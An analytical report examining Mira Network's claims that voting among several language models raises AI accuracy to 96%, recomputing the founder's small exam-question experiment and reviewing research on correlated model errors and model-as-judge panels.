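# Mira Network's accuracy and hallucination-reduction claims and the evidence for them

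## What Mira claims and what it has disclosed

Mira Network is a blockchain project that checks text written by artificial intelligence. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they present false or made-up statements as fact. Mira has several other models vote on whether a model's text is true, and can record the result on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. Its partners and the crypto press say the method raises factual accuracy from about 70% to about 96% and cuts hallucinations by 90%.

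CoinDesk's *Mira* lists the founders as Karan Sirdesai (chief executive), Ninad Naik (chief operating officer) and Sidhartha Doddipalli. Aroha Labs, a San Francisco company, develops the software. Mira opened its main network around 26 September 2025, according to the online encyclopedia IQ.wiki, and its token, MIRA, began trading on the exchange Binance the same day. Customers are supposed to pay for checks in MIRA, and operators of the checking computers deposit it as a guarantee of good conduct.

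### How the checking works on paper

The model that writes the content is called the generator, and the models that judge whether it is correct are called validators. According to an account Binance published on the day it listed Mira's token, a customer submits a text and specifies the expertise it calls for and how much agreement to require among validators. Software then splits the text into single claims. blocmates' *Mira Network* (2025), a guide whose publisher discloses that some of its team are deeply involved with Mira, gives the example of a sentence describing Arsenal as a London club with three Champions League titles. The sentence is split into a claim about the city, which is true, and a claim about the titles, which is false. A single vote on the whole sentence would not show which claim was false.

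Each claim then becomes a multiple-choice question with two to ten options, so that all validators answer an identically worded question. The network randomly assigns the questions to its computers, called nodes, and no node sees the full text. If enough validators choose the same answer, the network accepts the claim and issues a certificate, a cryptographically signed record of the outcome.

Splitting a text into claims can introduce mistakes. Binance TH's *What is Mira (MIRA)?* (2025) gives the example of a sentence that calls the Eiffel Tower "the most important landmark" in Paris, which becomes "an important landmark" after splitting. Validators would readily approve the second wording, and the customer would get a certificate for a claim the text never made. The example is a writer's illustration, not output from Mira's software, but it shows why a score for single claims may not apply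 to whole texts.

Mira requires deposits to deter operators from guessing instead of doing the work. With four options, the chance of guessing right five times in a row is (1/4)<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.1%, so guessers soon stand out and lose part of their deposit. This calculation doesn't cover operators who do the work but whose model has learned something false. According to CoinDesk, nodes earn MIRA when they align with the consensus and risk their deposit when they keep deviating from it, so a node that is right when the others are wrong counts as deviating.

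### The public figures

Most of the numbers in circulation appear in three publications, two of them from companies with a stake in Mira. io.net, which supplies Mira with computing power, published *Trustless AI* (2025) about the partnership. The crypto news site ChainCatcher summarised a report on Mira by the research firm Messari. Binance published its page on Mira while it was giving 20 million MIRA tokens to holders of its own coin.

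| Date | Speaker | Wording | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2025 | io.net, in *Trustless AI* | "97–98% accuracy rate for dozens of clients" | None |
| 22 May 2025 | Messari, as summarised by ChainCatcher | Factual accuracy raised "from 70% to 96%" in settings "such as finance and education" | None in the summary |
| 22 May 2025 | The same | "reduced the AI hallucination rate by 90%" | "team data" |
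| 26 September 2025 | Binance | "cuts errors by 90%, achieving 96% accuracy" | Consensus among models; no test cited |
| 26 September 2025 | Binance | "95%+ accuracy compared to the 70-75% baseline of current AI systems" | None |
| 26 September 2025 | Binance | "reduces AI error rates from ~27% to less than 5%" | Several models reaching consensus; no test cited |
| 26 September 2025 | Binance, on the education firm Learnrite | "84% reduction in error rates for AI-generated content" | None |

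The full Messari report, Mira's website and its litepaper were not accessible, so this section relies on secondhand accounts of all three. It is not known who paid for the Messari report. Messari's *Research Overview* describes a product line, Protocol Reporting, that "partners directly with protocols", alongside research the firm presents as its own, and the summary of the Mira report does not make clear which kind it was. The phrase "team data" does show that the 90% figure came from Mira and that Messari passed it on.

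The reported baseline accuracy varies. Messari gives 70%, while Binance gives 75% in one place, 70–75% in another and an error rate of 27%, or 73% accuracy, in a third. Rounding could explain these differences. The claimed 90% cut in errors is harder to reconcile with the other figures. Going from 70% to 96% accuracy reduces errors from 30% to 4%, a cut of 87%. Starting from a 27% error rate, the cut is 85%. For 96% accuracy to represent a 90% cut, the unchecked output would have to be right only 60% of the time, and none of the three publications reports a baseline that low. A 90% cut from Messari's baseline would give 97% accuracy, the bottom of io.net's range, but io.net gives no baseline. Either the 90% was rounded up or it comes from a measurement that Mira has not released.

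The percentages also measure different things. ChainCatcher reports a hallucination rate, Binance an error rate, and io.net an "accuracy rate" for clients. An exam question with two defensible answers counts as an error even if no model made anything up. The figures may also depend on how many items Mira rejects. A checking system that rejects doubtful items can reach very high precision, the share of accepted items that are correct, by accepting very few. A precision figure therefore needs to be reported with coverage, the share of all items the system accepts. None of the statements in the table gives coverage.

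The statements also differ in the setting they cover. One covers finance and education, another "dozens of clients", and a third "current AI systems" in general. The third is the least meaningful, because a model's accuracy depends on the questions. The same model can do badly on obscure constitutional law and almost perfectly on capital cities. Binance also promises "error-free" output on the same page where it allows for errors of up to 5%.

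The two publications from May 2025 came out four months before the main network opened, and Binance's page appeared on or about the network's first day, so their numbers do not measure how the main network performed in use.

Learnrite's figure at least attaches to a named customer and a definite task. The firm generates practice questions for demanding exams such as India's civil service examination, and Binance credits Mira with lifting its output from 40 verified questions a week to 1,200. That is a thirtyfold gain in speed. The claim about quality, the 84%, comes without an error rate before or after, the number of questions examined, or the name of anyone who examined them. (Binance uses a further 90% on the same page, for a crypto research assistant called Delphi Oracle. It refers to running costs and has nothing to do with accuracy.)

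### The one paper with a method

Binance's list of Mira's completed milestones links one piece of "core research" on accuracy, *Probabilistic Consensus through Ensemble Validation* (Naik, 2024). Ninad Naik, who wrote it, is Mira's co-founder and chief operating officer. He gives a personal email address and no affiliation, and thanks Doddipalli and Sirdesai, his two co-founders, for their advice. A reader who didn't know the company could not tell from the paper that Naik had a product to sell. Mira's best evidence therefore comes from inside the company, though founders often test their own inventions and the connection does not make the numbers wrong.

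Coinlive left out that connection when it relayed an item from the news outlet PANews. It called the result "a study published on Cornell University's ArXiv platform" and presented Mira as a company that had built on the idea. Cornell hosts arXiv, where Naik uploaded the paper, but nothing in the paper ties the university to the experiment. Coinlive also described the method as a majority vote, but the 95.6% it quoted came from Naik's stricter rule, which required all three validators to agree.

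Binance's own description is inaccurate in a different way, because it presents the paper as showing how "decentralized consensus" can improve accuracy "in real-time". Naik tested three commercial models on 78 exam questions, with no blockchain or network of operators, and concluded that the delay made the method better suited to batch processing than to real-time use. He also listed converting ordinary text into multiple-choice questions as future work, although Mira's product has to do this first.

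### Users and tokens

Mira's announcements emphasize scale. In its sponsored press release *Mira Reaches Major Milestone* (2025), dated 21 March, Mira Network reported 2.5 million users and two billion tokens a day across its applications. (Tokens here are the fragments of text that language models read and write, not MIRA coins.) Six weeks later, io.net reported more than 400,000 users. By late May, ChainCatcher's summary gave 4.5 million users and three billion tokens a day. On 26 September, Binance reported more than 12 million daily users, while Miller (2025), in *Mira Network's Mainnet Launch*, still gave 4.5 million on the same date. The publications may be counting different things, such as registered accounts and daily visitors, but they don't explain the differences.

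Even exact user and token counts would not measure how accurate the outputs are. A user count records how many people opened an app, and a token count records how much text passed through it, whether true or false. Measuring accuracy requires comparing outputs with ground truth, the correct answers as established by people or sources outside the system.

The first application listed in the March press release was Klok, a chat app that gives access to several models. Mira wrote in the release that Klok's verification features were "set to roll out in coming weeks", so the 2.5 million users included people whose answers were not yet being checked. It is also hard to say what 96% accuracy would mean for two of the other applications, the astrology app Astro and Amor, an AI companion for emotional support.

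### What the product documentation shows

Mira also sells checks directly to software developers through a service called Verify. Its documentation is on a generic hosting address that anybody could have set up, but it is very probably genuine. Mira Network's *API Overview* tells developers to send every request to a console address on Mira's own domain. Binance gives the same address for Mira's developer marketplace, and the accompanying software package also carries the domain's name. A stranger could have written these instructions, but the requests would still go to Mira.

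Mira's documentation describes a fairly simple service. A developer sends a statement, and the service extracts the claims, checks each one and returns a verdict. In the worked example in Mira Network's *Quickstart*, the statement is "The Earth orbits the Sun" and the reply contains only the verdict TRUE, the letter of the winning option and a token count. It includes no certificate and no record of which nodes voted. The diagram in Mira Network's *Introduction* shows the request passing through a gatekeeper, which checks the developer's key and balance, to a single box marked "Verify Service". Mira may have left the nodes out for simplicity, but a customer relying on this documentation could not confirm that independent operators had taken part. Customers top up their balance in dollars by card, with no mention of MIRA tokens, and a check typically costs between one and ten cents.

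Mira Network is inconsistent about which models it uses as validators. Its *AI Services for Verification & Inference* names GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, from three different developers, and says the service "determines truth through consensus voting". The sample bill in its *Billing & Usage* lists GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. The first two are OpenAI models from the same family, and all three are generations old by late 2026. The sample bill may be only placeholder text, but if it reflects the real service, the two OpenAI models could decide a vote by themselves.

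They could do so because of the voting rule. Developers set the number of validators that must agree, and Mira Network's *Error Reference* restricts the choice to two or three. Mira Network recommends two, as a way to save money, "unless you need higher consensus". With three validators, requiring two to agree is looser than the rule ChainCatcher attributed to the network, under which *more* than two thirds must agree. It is also looser than the unanimous vote behind the best-known accuracy figure. In Naik's experiment, agreement between any two of three validators gave a precision of 86.9%, almost nine points below the unanimous vote. The documentation pages that describe these settings give no accuracy figure for either.

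Mira planned several launches for 2026, according to the roadmap on Binance's page. Mira Proof, a tool for lawyers that checks the cases cited in a legal document, was due in beta early in the year and in general release by the summer. A public store of verified facts was to start on a test network, followed by a developer toolkit in the third quarter. By early December 2026, no announcement of any of these launches and no new accuracy study had surfaced, though Mira may have released some of the products quietly. Mira Proof would be the most informative of the three because anyone with access to court records can check whether a cited case exists.

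## Recomputing the experiment behind the 96% figure

Naik's experiment is small enough to recompute by hand. He prints the counts behind his main result, and most of the other counts can be worked out from his percentages. Based on these counts, the checker separated good exam questions from bad ones fairly well and rejected 42% of the questions.

### How the test worked

The generator, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 78 multiple-choice questions, with answers, in the style of India's Civil Services examination. Many questions of this type list several statements about a subject, such as a government office, and ask which are correct, so one wrong date can make the whole question wrong. Human experts judged 57 of the 78 question-answer pairs correct, a base accuracy (the share of the generator's output that is correct before any checking) of 73.1%.

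Three validators then answered the questions: Claude 3.5 Sonnet again, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Each received the question and the options and had to reply with a single letter, without access to the others' answers. Naik accepted a question only if all three agreed. They agreed on the correct answer to a question about seats reserved for disadvantaged groups in Indian city government. They split on one about the Cabinet Secretariat, partly because "established" could mean the office's formal creation or the start of its work. Naik presents that rejection as a success, though he doesn't report whether Claude's original answer was wrong.

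Unanimous consensus accepted 45 questions, of which 43 were correct.

### What the counts show

Precision and coverage describe what a checker accepts. The catch rate is the share of wrong items it rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct items it rejects. Naik reports precision, and the other three can be calculated from his counts.

| | No checking | Two validators agree | Three validators agree |
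|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 78 | 49 | 45 |
| Correct among accepted | 57 | 46 | 43 |
| Wrong among accepted | 21 | 3 | 2 |
| Precision | 73.1% | 93.9% | 95.6% |
| Coverage | 100% | 62.8% | 57.7% |
| Catch rate | 0% | 85.7% (18 of 21) | 90.5% (19 of 21) |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 19.3% (11 of 57) | 24.6% (14 of 57) |

The 73.1% covers all the questions Claude wrote, while the 95.6% covers only the 45 that the validators approved. The validators didn't correct any questions, and they rejected some correct ones, so the number of correct questions fell from 57 to 43. At the rates in this test, a user who asks 100 questions would get 55 right answers, 3 wrong ones and 42 rejections, rather than the 96 right answers that "raising accuracy from 73% to 96%" suggests.

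Naik labels the figure as precision in his results but writes of improved "accuracy" in his introduction, and the slogans also use "accuracy". A checker's accuracy, in the ordinary sense, is the share of its decisions that are right. This checker correctly accepted 43 questions and correctly rejected 19, so its accuracy was 62 out of 78, or 79.5%. Accepting every question would have been right 73.1% of the time.

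Precision also depends on the quality of what goes in. If *b* is the base accuracy, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate, then

precision = *b*(1 − *f*) / [*b*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)].

With the catch rate and false rejection rate from this test, precision would be 98.6% for a generator that was right 90% of the time and 88.8% for one that was right half the time. Even the 88.8% assumes the validators do equally well on harder material, which is doubtful. A single figure of 96% therefore can't describe how the checker would perform on "AI output" in general.

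### Mistakes in the printed results

The outcome table in the paper contains a slip. It lists 14 true negatives (wrong items rejected) and 19 false negatives (correct items rejected). Together with the 43 correct and 2 wrong items that the rule accepted, this would make 62 correct questions and 16 wrong ones, but Naik reports 57 and 21. Swapping the two numbers fixes the totals. It also reproduces his F1 score, which combines precision with the share of correct items accepted, since 2 × 43 / (45 + 57) = 0.843. With the original labels, F1 would be 0.804. The slip carries over into his discussion of the results. It was almost certainly accidental, because it makes the method look worse than it was.

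The reported precision, F1 score and confidence interval for two validators are consistent with one another, and the only count that fits all three is 46 correct out of 49 accepted. Adding a third validator removed one more wrong question and three correct ones. Naik found no clear difference between two validators and three in his own significance test (p = 0.265), which fits poorly with his suggestion that adding validators offers "a clear pathway" to higher precision.

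The row for the looser two-out-of-three rule can't be reconstructed. The test had 78 questions, so the only counts that round to the row's precision of 86.9% are 53 correct out of 61 accepted. Those counts give an F1 score of 0.898, but Naik reports 0.845. His confidence interval, 78.4% to 92.3%, is about as narrow as 90 accepted questions would give, which is more than the test contained. A stricter rule would normally give higher precision, so Naik is probably right that unanimity does better than two out of three, but the size of the gap is unknown. The 86.9% is the only published figure for a rule that Verify's customers can choose.

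### A condition the paper leaves out

Naik describes the rule as complete agreement among validators. His figures for how often they agreed suggest that he applied a further condition.

Claude and GPT-4o agreed on 89.7% of the 78 questions, GPT-4o and Llama on 87.2%, and Claude and Llama on 85.9%. The pairs therefore disagreed on 8, 10 and 11 questions respectively, a total of 29 disagreements. Whenever the three validators are not unanimous, at least two pairs disagree, so this can have happened on at most 14 questions. That leaves at least 64 questions on which the validators were unanimous, but only 45 were accepted.

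These figures can't be comparing yes-or-no verdicts instead of letters, because the total of 29 disagreeing pairs is odd. With only two possible verdicts, every split would be two against one and produce exactly two disagreeing pairs, so the total would be even. At least one question must therefore have drawn three different answers.

The most likely explanation is that the validators' shared letter also had to match Claude's original answer. If so, all three validators agreed with each other and contradicted that answer on at least 19 questions. That is the desired result when the original answer is wrong and the validators know the right one. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in MMStar, a published test of how well models understand images. On 134 of its 1,500 questions, every usable model answer was the same and differed from the official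 one. In such cases, the official answer may be wrong or the models may share a mistake, and a human has to find out which.

If this reading is right, agreement alone did not produce the 95.6%. The validators would have been unanimous on at least 64 questions, and Claude got only 57 right, so accepting every unanimous answer would have given a precision of at most 89%. This depends on Naik's agreement figures, which may themselves contain errors.

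### Where the slogans probably come from

Mira hasn't explained how it arrived at its public figures, so the matches below are inferences from arithmetic.

| Public figure | Closest match in the experiment |
|---|---|
| Error rate cut from "~27% to less than 5%" | 26.9% of all questions wrong, against 4.4% of accepted ones |
| "96% accuracy" | 95.6% precision |
| "84% reduction in error rates" at Learnrite | 26.9% to 4.4%, a cut of about 84% |
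| Errors or hallucinations cut by 90% | 21 wrong questions down to 2, a cut of 90.5% |
| "97–98% accuracy rate" | None |

The first match is the most convincing, since 27% is an unusual number to reach by chance. The 90% figure fits only if one counts wrong questions and ignores how many questions are left. That way of counting is generous, because throwing out 33 of the 78 questions at random, with no checking, would cut the number of wrong ones by 42% on average, to about 12.

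The origin of Learnrite's figures is less certain. According to Binance TH, the accuracy of the firm's questions rose from 75% to 96%, which cuts errors by exactly 84%. Those figures could come from Learnrite's own work, or they could be Naik's, rounded, since both concern questions for the same Indian exam. If both sets of figures have the same origin, Mira's customer story and its research paper are only one piece of evidence.

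The public versions also omit the uncertainty. Naik gives a 95% confidence interval of 85.2% to 98.8% for the three-validator precision, so the error rate among accepted questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 15%, a range that extends well above the claimed "less than 5%".

### How much the experiment supports

The experiment does show that the validators' votes carried information about correctness. Of the 45 accepted questions, 43 were correct, compared with 14 of the 33 rejected ones. If acceptance were unrelated to correctness, a split at least this favourable would occur less than once in a million tries.

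The trade is also good for a company that writes practice exams, because the generator can easily replace a rejected question. To end up with 100 accepted questions, the company would need to generate about 173. Four or five of the 100 would be wrong, compared with 27 if it checked nothing. It could also have people review only the rejected questions. In Naik's test, reviewers who judged those 33 questions perfectly would have recovered 14 good ones, bringing the total to 57 correct and 2 wrong, after reading fewer than half of the 78.

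The trade-off is worse for someone who needs one particular answer, such as a nurse checking a dose, because a rejection leaves them without one. It is worse still for a chain of dependent steps. Naik calculates that an error rate of 4.4% per step grows to a 20.2% chance of at least one error over five steps, and 59.5% over twenty, but he doesn't account for coverage. If each step had a 57.7% chance of acceptance, independently of the others, only about 6% of five-step chains would finish without a rejection. That is hard to reconcile with Binance's promise of AI that operates "without human oversight".

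One weakness in the design is that Claude was both the generator and one of the validators, so it may have gone easy on its own work. The agreement figures are reassuring on this point, because if the missing condition was a match with the original answer, Claude contradicted itself on at least 19 questions. But it could still have relied on the same false belief when writing a question and when answering it, and the test doesn't measure how often that happened.

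The ground truth is harder to assess. Naik says two experts had to agree, with a senior expert settling disputes, but in his acknowledgements he thanks one person "for providing the ground truth" and for advice on the test cases. That person may have organised the panel. Naik doesn't report how often the experts disagreed, or whether they judged the questions before seeing the validators' votes. Only two of the accepted questions were wrong, so two more errors would lower precision from 95.6% to 91.1%. He attributes one of the original two errors to an ambiguity about time and doesn't describe the other.

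He also replaced Llama 3 70B on the panel with the larger 405B model because the 70B model did worse in early tests. This was sensible, but he doesn't say whether those tests used the same 78 questions. If they did, he partly fitted the panel to the test, and the result will look better than it would on new questions.

Requiring Naik's validators to reply with a single letter may also have worked against the method. *IndicEval* (2026) tested models on questions from the Indian civil service exam itself, and in English Llama 3 70B scored 67% when it answered directly and 80% when it reasoned step by step first. Letting the validators reason might have saved some of the 14 good questions they rejected. In the same tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a single inexpensive Google model, scored 87% to 89%. These scores can't be compared directly with Naik's 73.1%, because answering exam questions is a different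 task from writing them, but they make his base accuracy a poor guide to "current AI systems".

Outsiders could not rerun the test exactly. Naik used Claude through its website and GPT-4o through the ChatGPT app, both on default settings, and companies change such products without notice. He took each model's first answer, although he had noticed that models sometimes answer the same question differently. The paper gives no link to the 78 questions, the expert judgements or the individual votes. Any one of these would probably resolve the questions about the agreement figures and the two-out-of-three rule.

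### How the product differs from the test

Naik started with exam questions that each had fixed options and a proposed answer, so the experiment did not test how well Mira's software splits ordinary text into claims. Mistakes in splitting add to the 4.4%.

The format of the vote may also differ. According to *Trustless AI*, Mira turns content into yes-or-no claims, whereas the sample questions in Naik's paper have four and eight options. Two validators that are both wrong always agree on a yes-or-no claim, but with eight options they may well choose different answers, which shows that at least one is wrong. If validators are wrong equally often in both formats, unanimity is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer on a yes-or-no claim.

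The voting rule has changed too. ChainCatcher's *Messari releases Mira research report* reports a two-thirds rule. Under that rule, three validators must all agree, as in the experiment. With ten validators, seven are enough, so the network could accept a claim over three objections, a situation unlike any Naik tested.

Naik also chose and ran the three models himself. On the network, paid operators do this, and they can save money by running smaller models. Naik's experience with Llama 3 70B suggests that this would lower the quality of the votes. An operator whose cheap model usually matches the majority would also escape Mira's penalties. Binance describes a phase of the network's growth in which several copies of the same model check the same request to expose dishonest operators. If the copies' votes also count towards the threshold, part of the consensus comes from copies of one model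 giving the same answer. The network's models might still do better than Naik's general-purpose ones, because CoinDesk reports that tasks go to operators specialised in the subject, but Mira has published no test of this.

### Repetitions and related tests

By early December 2026, no independent replication had surfaced. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) and *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) both list the rise from 73.1% to 95.6% among earlier findings. Neither paper repeats the experiment, so their figures come from the original measurement. Their summaries also omit that the method rejected 33 of the 78 questions.

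*Hallucination Free Automatic Question Answer Generation Intuitive Learning* reports other researchers' test of a similar idea on AI-written science and mathematics questions for American school exams. Repeated checking by several AI agents cut the rate of faulty questions by about half after one round and by more than 90% after seven. So a 90% reduction is achievable on this kind of task, though by a different method from Mira's.

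The closest large test of unanimity comes from Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*. Four models from different developers answered 674 olympiad problems, mostly in mathematics. Their most common answer was right 73.4% of the time. When all four agreed, which happened on 53% of the problems, they were right 92.5% of the time. That is remarkably close to Naik's result, with nearly nine times as many questions and newer models. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time, and on the broad knowledge test MMLU-Pro only 70.2%. Both were large improvements on the panel's overall scores there, 36.9% and 45.8%. (Those scores are surprisingly low for models of this generation, so there may have been a problem with how the answers were collected.)

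The rule can fail outright on even harder questions. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models judge proposed answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test experts designed to be extremely difficult. When five models all had to approve an answer, only 25% of the approved answers were correct, and the panel rejected about two thirds of the correct answers.

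## When agreement among models is evidence of truth

When the models all agreed, they were usually right on Liu's olympiad problems and usually wrong on the much harder questions that Nie and colleagues used. Voting theory explains much of this difference.

### The case for voting

In his 1785 jury theorem, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, and approaches certainty, if each voter is right more than half the time and the voters make their mistakes independently. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 89.6% of the time, and one among nine is right 98% of the time.

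When each voter is right less than half the time, the same arithmetic makes the majority less accurate than a single voter. Nine voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 27% of the time. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports language-model accuracy of 5.7% on yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where tossing a coin would give 50%. The exam's compilers kept only questions that leading models had failed, which partly explains the low score, but on such questions more votes still make the result worse.

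The simplest way to get more votes is to ask one model the same question repeatedly. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method, in which the model reasons through a question several times in different ways and the most common final answer is chosen. This raised accuracy on every reasoning task for all four models tested. But a model that has learned something false will keep repeating it. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases at least four fifths of the answers agreed, and in 48% of those cases the agreed answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but a smaller check on three Claude models found similar overconfidence.

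Voting works better with answers from different models than with repeated answers from one model. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, Liu found that one model sampled 32 times got 43.3% right, while four models from different developers, answering once each, got 70%. The four-model vote also matched or beat four AI systems trained to grade solutions. It needed no training and no answer key, which is much of its appeal to a company like Mira.

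There is also a theoretical reason to expect validators to outperform the generator. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, compares writing an answer with judging whether an answer is valid. A model that writes only valid answers must implicitly rule out every invalid candidate, so writing is at least as hard as judging. The paper proves that a model's error rate when writing is at least twice its error rate when judging, give or take some correction terms. However, the theorem uses random wrong answers, while a validator has the harder task of judging wrong answers that another model found plausible.

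Experiments give the argument some support. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues wrote questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then justified with false claims. When shown those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. It is therefore sensible to split a text into claims before checking it, as Mira does.

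### What shared mistakes do to a vote

Suppose each of three validators passes a false claim 20% of the time. If they err independently, all three pass it 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that once one validator has erred, each further one errs 60% of the time, because whatever misled the first is likely to mislead the others. All three then pass the claim 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 7.2% of the time, nine times as often. Each validator's own error rate is still 20%, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem.

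Adding validators of the second kind also helps less. A fourth would stop only 40% of the false claims that got past the first three, while a fourth independent validator would stop 80%.

Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of votes. Averaging *n* independent votes divides the variance of the result by *n*. If the errors of every pair of voters have correlation ρ (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), the variance falls only as far as it would with

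*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. However many voters join, this number cannot exceed 1/ρ. In the example above, ρ is 0.5 for a pair of validators, so three validators supply 1.5 effective votes and a thousand would supply just under two. The formula measures how much independent information the votes contain. It doesn't give the accuracy of the majority, which also depends on how good the voters are and whether they choose the same wrong answer.

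### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of how often models make the same mistakes, using published answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of answers from 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but almost every pair agreed more often than chance would predict.

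Three studies estimate effective votes directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) extended the approach to 32 models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, choose the better of two responses.

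| Study | Panel | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from seven families | 2.2 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 models | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, each with two prompts | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 |

In Kohli's main test, unanimity among the nine models was evidence of truth, but much weaker evidence than nine independent votes would have been. The models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 290 of those, or 90.9%, compared with about 68% for a single model. Nine independent voters of the same quality would have been right on practically all of the 319. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Some of those 51 items may have no clear answer, since the dataset was designed to capture human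 disagreement.

The best single model often does as well as the panel. Kohli's panel scored 0.2 percentage points higher than its best member on one dataset, but 6.5 and 2.5 points lower on two others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to voting because identifying the best model requires an answer key. Without one, a panel protects against picking a bad model.

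### Do stronger models err together more?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after controlling for shared developers and designs. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They compared only models from different developers, so copying within a company can't explain the trend.

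Hossain and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The three leading models in their study were right 92% of the time on average, with an error correlation of 0.56. The five small open models were right 66% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.20. These figures imply that when one leading model is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, the probability assumed in the worked example, compared with 47% for the small models. Two leading models would still both be wrong on only about 5% of all questions, compared with about 16% for two small ones, so replacing weak validators with strong ones is worthwhile even though the remaining errors are harder for a vote to catch.

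Part of the 0.56 correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key. When a label is wrong, good models all answer correctly and are all marked wrong. If 5% of the labels were wrong and the models' real mistakes were rare and completely independent, the measured correlation would still be about 0.56. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among the small models, but those models make so many mistakes that a few bad labels have little effect. Their finding that leading models share errors is solid, but the exact size of the correlation is less certain.

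### Why mathematics suits voting better than yes-or-no claims

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues are much more pessimistic about voting than Liu. They pooled 125 answers per question from five open models, on common sense, general facts, forecasting and expert knowledge. None of their five ways of combining the answers consistently beat a single answer. They argue that voting works in mathematics only because a separate checker can filter out wrong solutions. That can't be the whole explanation, because Liu's panel had no checker and still answered 85% of a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, with 99.5% accuracy when unanimous.

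A better explanation is that models making different mistakes in mathematics rarely arrive at the same wrong number. Liu's formula for unanimous error multiplies the probability that all the models are wrong by the probability that they then all choose the same wrong answer. It also allows for difficulty, since a third model will probably get a question wrong if two others have. For three validators with a 20% error rate and a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all are wrong is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.73, or 8.8%. If each wrong validator picks the most tempting wrong answer half the time, the chance that all three choose it is an eighth of that, or 1.1%. A yes-or-no claim has only one wrong answer, so the chance of unanimous error stays at 8.8%.

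Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe yes-or-no questions as the most favourable setting for voting, but Liu's formula makes them the least favourable. This may explain part of the two papers' disagreement. The Denisov-Blanch results still matter for Mira, which reportedly reduces content to yes-or-no claims.

Errors don't scatter when models have all learned the same shortcut. On the graduate science questions, Liu traced unanimous errors to habits such as giving a thermochemical quantity in the unit textbooks usually use, whatever unit the question asked for. Gaps in knowledge are less dangerous. The OpenAI paper predicts that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. If several models were asked for an obscure birthday, they would probably invent different dates, and the disagreement would expose the errors, but they could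 all say yes if asked whether a particular wrong date is correct.

### Models as judges

LLM-as-judge means using a language model to grade another model's output. Judges are known to favour their own output, and using a different company's model only partly removes this bias. Goel and colleagues had models mark answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked them the wrong way round. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, including models from other families. This happens because a judge that would give the same wrong answer marks it as correct.

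The way a question is asked also affects the answers. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the same five small models were about six points less accurate when they had to rate each response before choosing than when they compared the two directly. The order of the options can bias answers too. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked models to choose A, B, C or D in response to strings of random characters. There was no right answer, but the choices of some pairs of models still had a correlation as high as 0.35. If Mira's identically worded questions also list the options in the same order, a shared preference for one letter can look like agreement about the claim. Shuffling the options separately for each validator would easily fix this.

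Panels of models were an early answer to biased judges. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that several smaller models from different families judged better than one large model across six datasets, with less favouritism and at less than a seventh of the cost. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used three leading models to grade AI diagnoses for 300 hospital patients, a task that would have required over 10,000 expert judgements. The panel's scores agreed well with human experts' scores but were consistently stricter. The researchers could correct for this because they had 300 expert scores for comparison.

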